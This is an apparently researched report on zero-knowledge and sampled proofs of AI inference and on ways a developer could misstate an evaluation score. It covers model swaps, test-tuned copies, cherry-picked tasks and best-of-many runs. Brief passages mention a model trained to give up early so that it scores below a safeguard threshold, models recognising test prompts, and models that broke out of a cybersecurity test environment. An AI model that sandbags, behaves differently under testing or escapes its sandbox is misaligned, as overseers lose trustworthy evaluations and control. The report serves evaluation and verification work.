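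A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops, so a company can't cut a reply short, as it could with FlashProve. The proof also covers the random choices between tokens. The random seed depends on a number that the verifier supplies, which makes it harder for the company to try many seeds and keep the one that gives the best result. Checking these choices adds almost nothing to the proving time.

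Solberg reports that, for a long prompt and a reply of only 16 tokens, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer version of Qwen2.5-32B. Sable's companion program processes 4,096 input tokens in 1.3 seconds but needs 37 milliseconds to generate each token. If half of the 4,096 tokens were the model's own reply, generating them one by one would take about 77 seconds, which isn't much less than the 92.5 seconds for the proof. A busy server generates many replies at once and uses far less GPU time for each, so the real ratio would depend on how the company ran its test.

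Sable's main drawback is that its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. They gradually leak the weights, and the verifier sees the prompt and the reply. The proofs are also large, from 106 to 477 MiB for the three models, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. The invented company couldn't use Sable in this form without giving up the secrecy of both its tasks and its model.

### Other systems that prove a whole run

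DeepProve also proves every token of a reply, but for much smaller models. Xia and colleagues list its best speeds as 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and 86 for a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million. It ran on server processors without a GPU. *Seal, Then Sample*, which builds on DeepProve's code, identifies a gap in the checks on normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a layer. The checks accept a small range of results, and the paper doesn't show that every result in that range leads to the same tokens.

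In August 2026, the startup Attestable announced results for a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. Xia and colleagues report 53 tokens per second on one H100, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. Attestable calls these alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, and limits texts to 16,000 tokens. noze also cites a 2025 preprint in which proving Llama-3 8B took 150 seconds per token on one processor core.

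Because these systems prove models of different sizes, a better way to compare them is to multiply tokens per second by the number of weights the model uses for each token. The result is about 1.8 trillion for FlashProve, 1.6 trillion for Attestable, 1.4 trillion for Sable and 33 billion for zkLLM. By this measure, the three newest systems run at similar speeds, roughly 40 to 55 times as fast as zkLLM, though newer GPUs account for part of the gain.

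zkLLMPoT, the design by Liang and colleagues for measuring a secret model's loss, is harder to place. For a text of 512 tokens, they give a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Checking takes under half a second. But these are sums of separately timed operations, and a complete proof might take longer.

Liang and colleagues chose to prove a finished model's loss because proving how a developer trained it takes far longer. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image model. For language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report two to four minutes to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights. Proving the step takes about a thousand times as long as running it, and a full training run has many thousands of steps.

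### Proving only part of a run

The sampling system in *Seal, Then Sample* takes less time because it proves only some parts of a run. The company commits to the numbers that pass from each part to the next, then proves the first part, the last part and a random selection of the others. On the small model TinyLlama, proving 7 of 47 parts took 22% of the time needed to prove them all.

The largest test used Llama-2-70B on a machine with 2 TB of memory and no GPU. The run had 163 parts, and the system proved five: the first, the last and three chosen at random from the other 161. Proving these five took 1,259 seconds and produced a 4.34 MiB proof, which took 46 seconds to check. If one of those 161 parts was false, the chance of catching it was 3 in 161, or 1.9%.

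A cheating company might need to falsify only one part. It could replace the numbers at one point in the run with numbers that lead to the answer it wants, then compute everything after that correctly. To catch this 95% of the time, the verifier would have to check 153 of the 161 parts, which would save almost nothing. Sampling works better against a company that cheats in many places. With eight false parts and 20 random checks, the verifier has about a 66% chance of catching at least one.

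A public random number published after the commitment should determine the selection, as with an auditor's sample of tasks. If the selection depended only on the commitment, the company could keep changing the commitment until the selection missed the false parts. Each attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. The prototype also isn't zero-knowledge, so it wouldn't keep the company's weights secret.

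Song's FlashProve-Next samples computations too, but allows for small rounding errors so a provider can keep running its ordinary floating-point model. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time. At the default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the computation needed for a proof by about 6.6.

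Song set these limits with cost-cutting providers in mind. Answering with a cheaper model changes nearly every step of the computation. A company that wants a higher benchmark score can cheat with far fewer changes, because the final diagnosis may be only 20 tokens in a transcript of thousands, and even the 10% limit would allow the company to replace all 20.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that requires even less computation. The provider commits to all the numbers in a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then opens the values along one path through the network, producing a proof of about 1.7 MB. The method assumes that the internal values of different models can be told apart, and it doesn't prove that the whole computation was correct.

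| System | Model tested | Computing time per 1,000 tokens | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 392 s on one A100 | How the model chose the tokens of a reply |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | About 700 s on a server without a GPU | Exact results of normalisation steps |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | 256 s on one A100, for the main operations | A complete run, and any written answer |
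| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 19 s on one H100 | Texts over 16,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 9 s on one H100 | All but one token by default, random choices, and where a reply ends |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 23 s on one RTX PRO 6000 | Texts over 16,384 tokens; it also doesn't hide the weights |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 1,259 s for the one run tested, without a GPU | 158 of the 163 parts; it also doesn't hide the weights |
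| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 600 million weights | 450 s of GPU time for one proof | By default, just under half of the computation and of the tokens |

FlashProve and Sable both prove an integer copy of the model, which sometimes outputs a different token than the original does. Neither proves that an answer is right or that the agent's tools worked as the company says.

### What the 200 tasks would cost

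Suppose the invented company's model reads and writes one million tokens on each task, including code, logs and its own reasoning. The 200 tasks would total 200 million tokens. At FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens a second, proving them would take about 1.8 million seconds, or 505 H100-hours. That is about three weeks on one H100, or five hours on 100 of them. At an assumed price of $3 per H100-hour, the proofs would cost about $1,500, a small expense for a company that trains large AI models.

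That estimate counts every token once, so it assumes the optional setting that checks a whole reply in one proof. Under the default policy, the cost depends on how many of the tokens the model wrote. If it wrote 100,000 of the million tokens in each task, the company would need 20 million proofs, which is more than the 16 million requests that one commitment allows. At about nine seconds each, the proofs would take about 51,000 H100-hours and cost about $150,000.

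Checking the result would also be a lot of work. At 1,024 tokens per proof, 200 million tokens make about 195,000 proofs, totaling 3.7 TB. Checking them would take about 1,140 hours on one processor core, or two days on a 24-core machine checking 24 proofs at a time. A large evaluator could manage this, but few ordinary readers would try.

The company could make checking faster for readers by adding one proof that all the others are valid. Solberg has started building this for Sable, but so far has finished only the part that proves the hash calculations. Solberg estimates that the first stage would add about 10% to the cost of the main proof. The finished system would also need to hide secret data, which the main proof doesn't do.

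### Long texts

The figure of 505 H100-hours has a more serious problem than the choice of setting, because it treats each task as nearly 1,000 separate windows of 1,024 tokens. But an AI agent's output may depend on an error message it read 50,000 tokens earlier. A proof of a short window would show only what the model writes after reading that window alone, which may be quite different from what it wrote during the test. Nobody has shown FlashProve's rate at the context lengths research agents use.

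Proving takes more time per token as texts get longer because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable proves four texts of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds, but a single text with the same total length takes 398 seconds. If the time per token rises steadily with text length, these two results allow a rough estimate of how proving time would grow for a model like Qwen2.5-32B.

| Length of each text | GPU-hours for 200 million tokens | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
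|---|---|---|
| 16,384 tokens | 1,350 | $3,400 |
| 100,000 tokens | 4,700 | $12,000 |
| One million tokens | 41,000 | $101,000 |

Only the first row is within the range Solberg tested. Sable ran out of GPU memory on a text of about 32,000 tokens, so the longer texts would need changes to the software or several GPUs working together. Models built for long texts often reduce the number of comparisons, which could make them cheaper to prove than the table suggests. For an important safety claim, a company could probably afford even the proof in the last row.

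For Sable, the leak of the weights would be a bigger problem than the price. The first row requires about 12,200 proofs. By Solberg's formula, anyone who had them all would have about 36% of the encoded weights. Half is enough to recover the whole model, so a second run of the test would reveal enough to do so.

### Proving a sample of the tasks

The company could also save money by committing to all 200 transcripts but proving the model's runs for only 30, chosen at random in the same way as an auditor's sample. At FlashProve's rate, this would take 76 H100-hours instead of 505, and readers would have about 29,000 proofs to check instead of 195,000. As with flawed tasks, the chance of catching at least one faked transcript would be 97% if 20 were faked, but only 28% if two were.

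Checking a sample of tasks gives better protection than checking a sample of the parts of a single run, because one false part can change an entire answer, while faking one transcript changes the company's score by at most half a percentage point.

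## Does a valid proof show which model was tested?

If the hypothetical company proves all 200 runs and every proof is valid, readers know that the weights behind the commitment c_W passed 124 of the committed tasks. The company says these are the weights of Model A, which it sells, but the statement it proved doesn't include that name. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that such a proof ties an output to the committed weights, not to any outside reference model. They also found that a valid proof doesn't establish how much computation a model needs.

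### The name beside the commitment

When a model's weights are public, as with Qwen2.5-32B, anyone can check whether it was the model tested by downloading the weights, computing the commitment and comparing it with the one in the proof. Solberg expects a public registry to list the commitment when a model comes out, along with a hash of the lookup tables and other constants in the computation. The server that answers requests must not supply either of them, because a dishonest server could supply the commitment to a model that is cheaper to run.

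Outsiders can't repeat this check on the invented company's model because its weights are secret. Knowing the architecture doesn't help much, since a company often trains many versions of a model with the same architecture. Audrey Tang's escrow plan, which puts a hash in the name of each deployed version, would make it harder to reuse a name for different weights. But the company could still report a name and hash for weights that no customer ever uses.

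A correctly proved score of 62% can mislead readers in four ways. The company may have tested a different model from the one it released, or a version it tuned for the test. It may have left a stronger internal model untested. Or the version it can generate proofs for may differ from the one it serves to users.

### A different model from the one released

The company might test a larger, unreleased Model B and report the score under Model A's name. Every proof would be valid for Model B's commitment.

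A benchmark score can also mix two models' answers without any fraud. Claude Fable 5's filters sent some prompts to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its index and counted the older model's answers in Fable 5's score. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the switch could happen halfway through a task, and testers had to search separate logs to find it because Anthropic's software didn't record it in the answer. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Proofs would have made the switches easy to notice, because text from Opus 4.8 wouldn't verify against a commitment to Fable 5's weights.

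Customers may also get the tested weights with different settings. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on configurations that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public service, and that other leading developers do much the same. Outside evaluators sometimes can't check the final settings. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test whether GPT-5.5's final configuration was effective.

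A commitment to the weights alone wouldn't solve this, because it doesn't cover hidden prompts, filters or limits on reasoning. Song has the provider commit to the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. The first version of that design still leaves out separate filter models, which would need their own commitments.

### A version tuned for the test

The company could also copy Model A, train the copy for a few days on problems like the 200 tasks, and commit to the copy. If it then sold the original, customers would get a model that had never scored 62%.

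This is harder to spot than a swap for a larger model, because the copy has the same architecture and number of weights as the original, and may run at the same speed and write in the same style. The commitments don't show how similar the two models are. With fresh salt, even two commitments to identical weights look unrelated.

Tuning can also lower a score. If the company's policy requires extra safeguards at a score of 60%, the company could train a copy of the model to give up early on research tasks and prove a score of 55%. The proof would be valid, but the model that the company's customers and staff use could still score 62%.

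If the company sells the tuned copy, its customers get the model it tested. But practice on similar tasks may have made the model better at the test without making it better at research.

### A stronger model that nobody tested

Suppose the company tests and sells Model A, and everything it says about that model is true, but its engineers use Model B, which would score 80%. A reader who judged the company's progress in automating AI research by Model A's 62% would badly underestimate it.

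A company's unreleased model can be well ahead of its released one. In the scores that Anthropic published in August 2026, an unreleased model was 12.5 percentage points ahead of the released Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed both scores, but a company that wanted to look less advanced could have tested only the released model. Tests of how well models do AI research are especially easy to misread this way, because a company can use its strongest model to speed up its own research without releasing it.

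The proof covers only one set of weights, so it can't show that none of the company's other models would score higher. To show that, the company would need to prove a score for every model it has. Outsiders could check each proof, but they would have to trust the company that it had listed every model.

### A provable copy that differs from the served model

Even an honest company may prove a score for a model that no customer uses. Sable and FlashProve both prove results from integer copies of models, while most companies serve floating-point versions. Solberg measured how much this difference matters for three models, using Wikipedia text, the multiple-choice test MMLU and the maths problems in GSM8K.

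| Model | Positions where both versions pick the same next token | MMLU, original and integer version | GSM8K, original and integer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 83.2% and 81.8% | 88.6% and 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 81.8% and 80.4% | 93.9% and 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 79.6% and 78.0% | 92.7% and 91.4% |

No score falls by more than 1.7 points, even though many tokens change, because a different word often leads to the same answer. The integer versions still lose more than versions in FP8, a common 8-bit floating-point format. In Solberg's tests, the FP8 versions picked the same token as the originals at about 95% of positions and lost at most half a point on either test.

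More individual results changed than the difference in total scores suggests. Of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, the original Qwen3-32B solved 54 that the integer version missed, and the integer version solved 31 that the original missed. The two versions got different results on 85 problems, or 6.4%, although their scores differ by only 1.7 points. At the same rates, the invented company's model would lose about eight of its passes on the 200 tasks and gain about five others. An auditor who compared the proved transcripts with the company's original test records would find many disagreements even if the company had not cheated.

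Some of the lost accuracy on GSM8K came from a change in how the model writes. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 answers with step-by-step musing in the style of "Okay, let's see", compared with 92 for the original. Both versions were wrong more often when they answered that way. A company that also tests for safety should therefore repeat those tests on the integer version, since rounding can change a model's behavior as well as its accuracy.

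More precise integers would help, but they would take longer to prove. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg traced about a third of the loss in text prediction to the 8-bit numbers the model uses to compare words. Using 12 bits there would add an estimated 30% to 68% to the proving time. For the Qwen3 models, a better division of the existing precision recovered between a quarter and a half of the loss without adding to the proving time.

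Less is known about FlashProve's accuracy. Its integer copy of Llama 4 Maverick picks a different token than the 16-bit model does at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks on the copy and started from a third party's compressed 4-bit version of the weights.

### Why the company has to serve what it proves

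These differences cause a bigger problem when the company tries to prove replies it has already sent to customers. Suppose it serves the floating-point model but can prove only the integer copy's outputs. If both versions always choose the most likely token, agree on 99% of tokens, and disagreements are independent, the copy will exactly reproduce a 500-token reply only about once in 150 attempts, so an honest company would fail almost every check.

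Solberg therefore requires the company to serve the integer version, so that customers get the model that was tested, although it is slightly less accurate. Serving it is practical, at least for Qwen2.5-32B. With one request at a time, Solberg's program generates 27.5 tokens a second, compared with 21.0 for the 16-bit original in SGLang, a widely used serving program. With 32 requests at once, it generates tokens at 79% of the speed of an FP8 version and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

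A looser check, such as FlashProve's optional setting for whole replies, could accept some replies from the ordinary model. Song objects that an integer copy "is not what runs" and checks the floating-point model instead. In trials on five models, this method wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million honest pieces of computation, so honest companies would rarely fail. However, its loose default limits also make it easier for dishonest ones to pass.

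### Linking the test to customers' replies

Once the company serves a version it can prove, it can link its test result to its product in four steps:

1. Before the test, it records the commitment c_W in a public log.
2. It proves that the weights behind c_W passed 124 of the 200 committed tasks.
3. After the release, it proves that replies to customers also come from the weights behind c_W.
4. Customers and auditors take c_W from the log, and check both sets of proofs against it.

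If the company tested Model B or a tuned copy but serves Model A, it can't complete step 3. If it does complete the step, the same weights passed the test and produced the customers' replies, so customers don't have to rely on the model's name. This link would also expose a swap by someone else, such as a routing service that secretly uses a cheaper model.

*AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. An auditor could use such a proof to check whether the running model is the one outside evaluators tested or a modified version their results no longer cover. Developers could also use it to detect tampering by an insider. Tang's escrow plan, set out in *safety cases we can check together*, suggests using such proofs until the escrowed model becomes public. Tang also warns, based on work on publishing a recommendation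 engine, that releasing weights doesn't by itself establish which system a company released.

A popular service could quickly use up a FlashProve commitment and need a new one. Each time the company makes a new commitment, it has to prove that the weights haven't changed, because otherwise it could switch models. It could prove that the weights match by showing that the polynomials for the old and new tables of weights have the same value at a random point, without revealing that value. Song's commitment doesn't get used up. If the company does update its weights, the new commitment has no test result until the company runs the 200 tasks again.

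Linking the weights doesn't guarantee that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does with customers. The company could give the model a different hidden prompt in the test, or the model could learn to recognise test prompts and treat them differently. Solberg's checking program guards against hidden prompts by requiring the full text the model read, including anything the company added before the customer's message. A company that wants to keep its system prompt secret would have to include it in the hidden part of a zero-knowledge proof.

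### Choosing which replies to prove

Proving every reply would multiply the company's computing bill. Gong and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement in which the company answers immediately and proves a reply later only if someone selects it for an audit. The company must keep whatever it needs to repeat the computation, such as the exact prompt, the settings and the random seed.

The auditor must choose which replies to check after customers have received them. If the company knew beforehand which requests would need a proof, it could send those to the tested model and the rest to another. For the same reason, an auditor who sends test requests should use ordinary customer accounts. The company should sign each reply so that it can't later deny having sent it. The signature is only the company's own statement, so it doesn't show which model wrote the reply, but it fixes the text that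 the proof must cover. As with an audit of the tasks, a refusal to provide a proof for a selected reply should count as a failure.

The number of proofs an auditor needs depends on how often the company might cheat. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies services that save money by answering only a fraction of requests with a substitute model. If the substitute writes 10% of the replies, a random sample of 30 has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of including at least one of its replies. If it writes only 1%, the auditor needs about 300 replies to reach 95%. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens takes about 46 minutes on one H100, assuming each proof checks a whole reply. A random audit would probably miss a company that substitutes one reply in a million, and it would be the wrong way to look for that reply if it went to an important customer.

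Random selection also raises a privacy problem, because the auditor has to read customers' prompts and replies unless the proofs hide them. Customers could instead check their own replies and report any that fail, but then the sample would include only customers who chose to take part.

Outsiders can also check for substituted models without proofs, by comparing a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models because their answers followed a different pattern. But a different system prompt can make an honest service look dishonest. *AgentProv* therefore compares the tools that models choose to use, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in its tests. *API-TAIL* tries to allow for the many legitimate ways to run a model, and accepts up to a 10% chance of flagging an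 honest service. These methods take few resources and work without the service's cooperation, but they require a trusted copy. If the model is secret, the company would have to supply that copy and could supply the wrong one.

### Models missing from the log

The log can reveal models that the company committed to but never discussed. If it contains commitments to five models and the company reports a score for only one, outsiders can ask about the other four. They still can't tell whether those are stronger models, early versions or failed experiments, but the company has to explain them.

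If a company never commits to Model B and its engineers use it only internally, Model B has no log entry, no published score, and no replies that a customer could submit for checking. Every audit of Model A would still succeed. A law could require developers to commit to each model as soon as they finish training it, but the log would look the same whether a company had obeyed the law or kept one model back.

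To find Model B, an inspector would need evidence from outside the log, such as staff testimony or records of what the company's computers were doing. Constantin reports that regulators could use proofs like FlashProve's to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. They would first have to know about all the chips, because the company could run Model B on undeclared ones.

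## Can these schemes expose chosen tasks, unreported runs and training on the test?

A company that can keep a whole model out of the public log can also leave out runs and tasks. Even if the hypothetical company tests the model it sells and proves all 200 runs, its 62% could mislead readers if it picked tasks that suited the model, trained it on the test, or reported only the best of many runs. Commitments can prevent some of this, but only if the company makes them in the right order and outsiders know how many it made.

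### Picking the tasks

Suppose the company has 400 solved engineering problems and its model passes 160 of them, or 40%. The company keeps 124 that the model passed and 76 that it failed, deletes the other 200, and commits to the ones it kept. It can then prove a score of about 62%. An auditor who opened 30 of the tasks would find no fault in them, because every one is a real problem with a fair grader. A company that wanted a low score could instead keep mostly problems that the model failed.

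The company could also commit to several task sets and open only the one with the best result. It would gain little if it formed the sets at random. With 1,000 problems split into five random sets of 200 and an overall pass rate of 55%, the best set would score about 59% on average. The company would gain far more by putting its easiest problems in one set.

A random draw prevents the company from choosing which tasks are on the test. The company commits to a pool of 2,000 tasks, and a public random number published later determines which 200 are used. To raise its score, the company would have to fill the whole pool with easy tasks. The draw also adds some chance variation to the score. If the model would pass 55% of the pool, its score on the 200 drawn tasks would be within about seven percentage points of 55% in 95% of draws.

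*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a version for program-generated tasks, like the logic puzzles mentioned earlier. This version takes its random number from a named lottery. Several auditors can share the same test, and the model's saved answers can support more than one scoring rule. The method assumes that nobody involved has a feasible and worthwhile way to influence the lottery.

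The company must not be able to repeat the draw either. If it changes one salt, it gets a new commitment and therefore a new random selection. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives the example of a cheat whose 1,000 items include ten bad ones. An audit of 100 random items misses all ten about 35% of the time, but if the cheat secretly makes five attempts and shows only the best, that rises to 88%. In the earlier example, where 20 of the invented company's 200 tasks are flawed and the auditor opens 30, ten secret attempts would raise the company's chance of escaping from 3% to 28%.

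Their protocol, NoCherry, prevents this with a name that the company and the auditor agree on in advance. The company sends its commitment to several independent servers, and each accepts only one commitment under that name. A network called drand publishes a random number every three seconds, and a number published a few seconds after the commitment determines which items are selected. The company sees the selection at once, so it could abandon a bad draw and blame a faulty server. The auditor therefore asks the servers directly what the company registered. If the company doesn't open the selected items, it fails the audit. One honest server is enough to enforce the limit of one commitment, provided the auditor requires a receipt from every server.

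The strict rule can also fail an honest company when a server really breaks down. In one set of 140 local trials with artificial delays, 126 commitments reached all three servers in time. The other 14 failed when the delays between servers reached 2.5 to 3 seconds.

NoCherry can't show that the company put everything relevant into the pool. Karamuk and colleagues compare this to election audits, which need a separate check that no ballots are missing. The invented company could publish a rule for its pool, such as every bug that took an engineer more than four hours to fix between January and June. An inspector could then compare the pool with the company's bug tracker. If the tracker listed 2,600 such bugs and the pool held 2,000, the company would have to explain why the other 600 were missing.

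### The best of 27 runs

Now suppose the tasks are fair, but the company has 27 versions of its model, each with a true pass rate of 55%. Runs on 200 tasks would average 110 passes, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 7.0. The highest of 27 independent results is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best run would pass about 110 + 2.0 × 7.0 = 124 tasks, or 62%. The company could publish a valid proof of that run without mentioning the other 26.

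| Independent runs | Expected best score | Chance that at least one run passes 124 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 3% |
| 3 | 58% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | 24% |
| 27 | 62% | 52% |
| 100 | 64% | 94% |

The company wouldn't need 27 versions, because it could run one model 27 times with different random seeds. As with repeated attempts at a single task, the gain is smaller when tasks differ in difficulty. If every version had a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of the benchmark and a 20% chance for each task in the other half, the average score would still be 55%, but the best of 27 runs would score about 60%.

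### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the study of Chatbot Arena that Cruz and Aji cite. Users of the site compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site turns their votes into scores. Developers could keep the scores of unreleased versions private. The researchers found that Meta tested all 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. They counted 43 when they included the site's separate ranking for image tasks. Google had ten on the main ranking, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

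Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. To measure the benefit of multiple entries, they submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The researchers' simulation is less convincing because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

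In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the ranking, rejects the simulation because its result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It adds that any developer may test private versions and that it had helped Cohere test nine. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes between picking a version that is truly better and picking one that got a lucky score. LMArena considers helping developers find the better version part of a benchmark's job.

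LMArena also objects that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. They do, but a developer who publishes the higher of two uncertain scores still benefits from the uncertainty. Even a version that reliably scores higher may not be a better model. The blogger Simon Willison notes that voters seem to like bulleted lists and answers of a certain length.

LMArena's low estimate doesn't apply to the invented company. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes, so the bias is less than two percentage points, compared with seven in the best-of-27 example. It is smaller mainly because 3,000 votes measure a model about four times as precisely as 200 tasks do. The Arena also keeps collecting votes after a release, so a lucky score tends to fall, whereas a company that has proved one lucky run can stop testing.

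Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions per developer at a time. LMArena planned a milder change. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

### A numbered register

The Arena's operators could publish every score because they see every entry. The invented company tests its own model, so it would have to record each run in a public register before starting it. Each entry would contain the commitments to the weights, tasks and scaffold, and the rule for choosing the random seed. The company would later have to add a proved score or a reason for its absence, such as a power failure. Because the entries have consecutive numbers, readers could see when one has no result.

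Readers could then take the number of runs into account when judging a score. Suppose they accept at most a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that a model with a true pass rate of 55% does better than that. If the company ran the model once, the model would have to pass at least 123 tasks. If the company ran it 27 times, the best run would have to pass at least 131, so a score of 124 would no longer be convincing. A cautious reader would count every started run, so that the company couldn't lower the threshold by saying that most of its runs crashed.

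*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a protocol for checking whether AI agents have made real discoveries. Each audit that begins uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it. An independent authority is supposed to anchor the records before each audit so that outsiders can spot any that are missing. The audits reported so far were local trials without such an authority.

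Some researchers already impose similar rules on themselves. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a set of studies of neural networks that model fluids, used sealed test data. In two of the studies, before opening the data, the researchers committed to the hash of every version they would score. Their software loaded the data only if they had also committed to an analysis plan and left it unchanged. This helps honest researchers avoid choosing a version or a method after seeing the results. It wouldn't stop a dishonest company, which could open the files with other software.

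Encryption can make the record harder to avoid if the person running the test doesn't have the unencrypted data. In a system called *STAR* (2019), researchers run statistical tests on encrypted data with the help of a decentralised certifying authority. Each test leaves a record, so a researcher can't run 20 tests and report only the one that worked. The invented company could bypass such a system because it wrote its own tasks and has them unencrypted. The approach would suit a benchmark whose tasks belong to somebody else.

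### Recording runs without showing how many there were

A company might object to a public register because the number and timing of its entries would reveal how much it uses its models. Commenters in an online forum discussion about logging AI agents' work suggested a way to avoid this. The company would keep a private log and publish a commitment to it every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened, so outsiders couldn't tell a busy hour from an idle one. The company could later reveal one entry, with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry was in the log at the stated time and that the company had only added to the log since then.

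Benchmark runs last much longer than 50 milliseconds, so one commitment an hour might be enough. That would mean 24 a day instead of about 1.7 million.

This log protects a company's business information, but it also hides the 26 runs that readers would want to know about. The company would need to prove a fact about the whole log, for example that it contains exactly one run on the committed tasks between March and June. It could prove this without revealing anything else in the log.

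### Runs outside the log

The company can still copy the weights and tasks to another computer and run the test there without logging it. A proof about the whole log covers only what the company entered, so an inspector would need outside evidence to detect the unlogged run, just as they would to detect a model missing from the log.

But the company can agree to rules that make hidden runs less useful. It commits to one version of the model, and a future public random number then sets the seed for a single official run, which the company has to report whatever the result. If all 27 versions have a true pass rate of 55%, a lucky result in a private run doesn't carry over, and the expected score on the official run is still 55%.

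Private runs would still help the company find a version that does especially well on those 200 tasks. Drawing the tasks at random after the company commits to the weights would remove much of that advantage too, but it wouldn't stop the company from training on the whole pool.

### Training on the test

The company can train its model on its 200 tasks before or after committing to them without changing the hash. A proof that the model passed 124 of them would still be valid.

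Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify five ways information about a test's answers can reach a model. They find that keeping the test private prevents only one, which they call direct contamination.

| Kind of contamination | How it could affect the company's test | What could prevent or reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data contains a task, perhaps in different words | Keeping the tasks out of the training data |
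| Derivative | The model trained on the code and messages that a task came from | Tracking the source of each task |
| Temporal | The model trained on a later report that explains the bug | Using problems nobody had solved when training ended |
| Distributional | The model trained on many similar bugs and learned the pattern | Changing details of the tasks to see whether the score holds up |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | Removing answers from the test environment, blocking the internet and reading transcripts |

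Keeping the tasks private prevents direct contamination only if the people training the model can't get them. This is plausible when an outside evaluator keeps the tasks on its own computers. The invented company has both the tasks and the training data, so the tasks could accidentally end up in the training data, for example if the company trains on its internal documents.

Whether the other kinds make a score misleading depends on what the company claims. Training on the company's own code is fair preparation if the claim is that the model works well with that code. But a model that remembers how an engineer fixed each bug hasn't shown that it can solve new research problems.

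Acquired contamination, where a model obtains answers during the test, can happen even if its training was clean. For example, a coding task may include a history of software changes that contains the correct fix. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into another organisation's systems. Accounts differ on whether they obtained an answer key by doing so. A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't reveal that a model had obtained answers in this way.

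Angulo and colleagues propose a form on which a developer states what it did about each of five kinds of contamination, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Two coders first checked how well 38 existing reports cover these points. They found that 5% of the reports fully described their checks for direct contamination, and none addressed all five kinds. The coders often disagreed, so these figures are rough. Outsiders can't verify the answers a developer gives on the form.

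### Committing to the weights before the tasks exist

A model can't have trained on a task that nobody had written when its training ended. Konwinski (2024), in *konwinski prize*, wrote that the organisers of the K Prize, a contest for open-source AI programmers, would collect new test problems only after the deadline for entries. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, reported that 616 teams had entered and that the organisers would start collecting the test set. He offered a million dollars to the first open-source system to score over 90%.

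The invented company could copy this by committing to its weights and then using only bugs that its engineers fix afterwards. But it could now try those bugs on the finished model and keep the ones it passes. Preventing both kinds of cheating takes several steps in a fixed order:

1. The company publishes the rule for which problems enter the pool, with commitments to the scaffold and grader.
2. It commits to the weights.
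3. It adds every later problem that meets the rule to the pool, then commits to the pool and publishes its size.
4. It enters the run in the register and names a future public random number.
5. That number selects the tasks and the seed, and the company reports the result, good or bad.

An inspector still has to check that the company didn't leave problems out in step 3. The procedure is also slow. If the engineers solve ten suitable problems a week, filling a pool of 300 takes 30 weeks, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Cruz and Aji would bar people who write tasks for their LLM Olympiad from entering models in the same round. A company could separate the staff who collect its tasks from those who train its models, though outsiders would have to trust that the separation worked.

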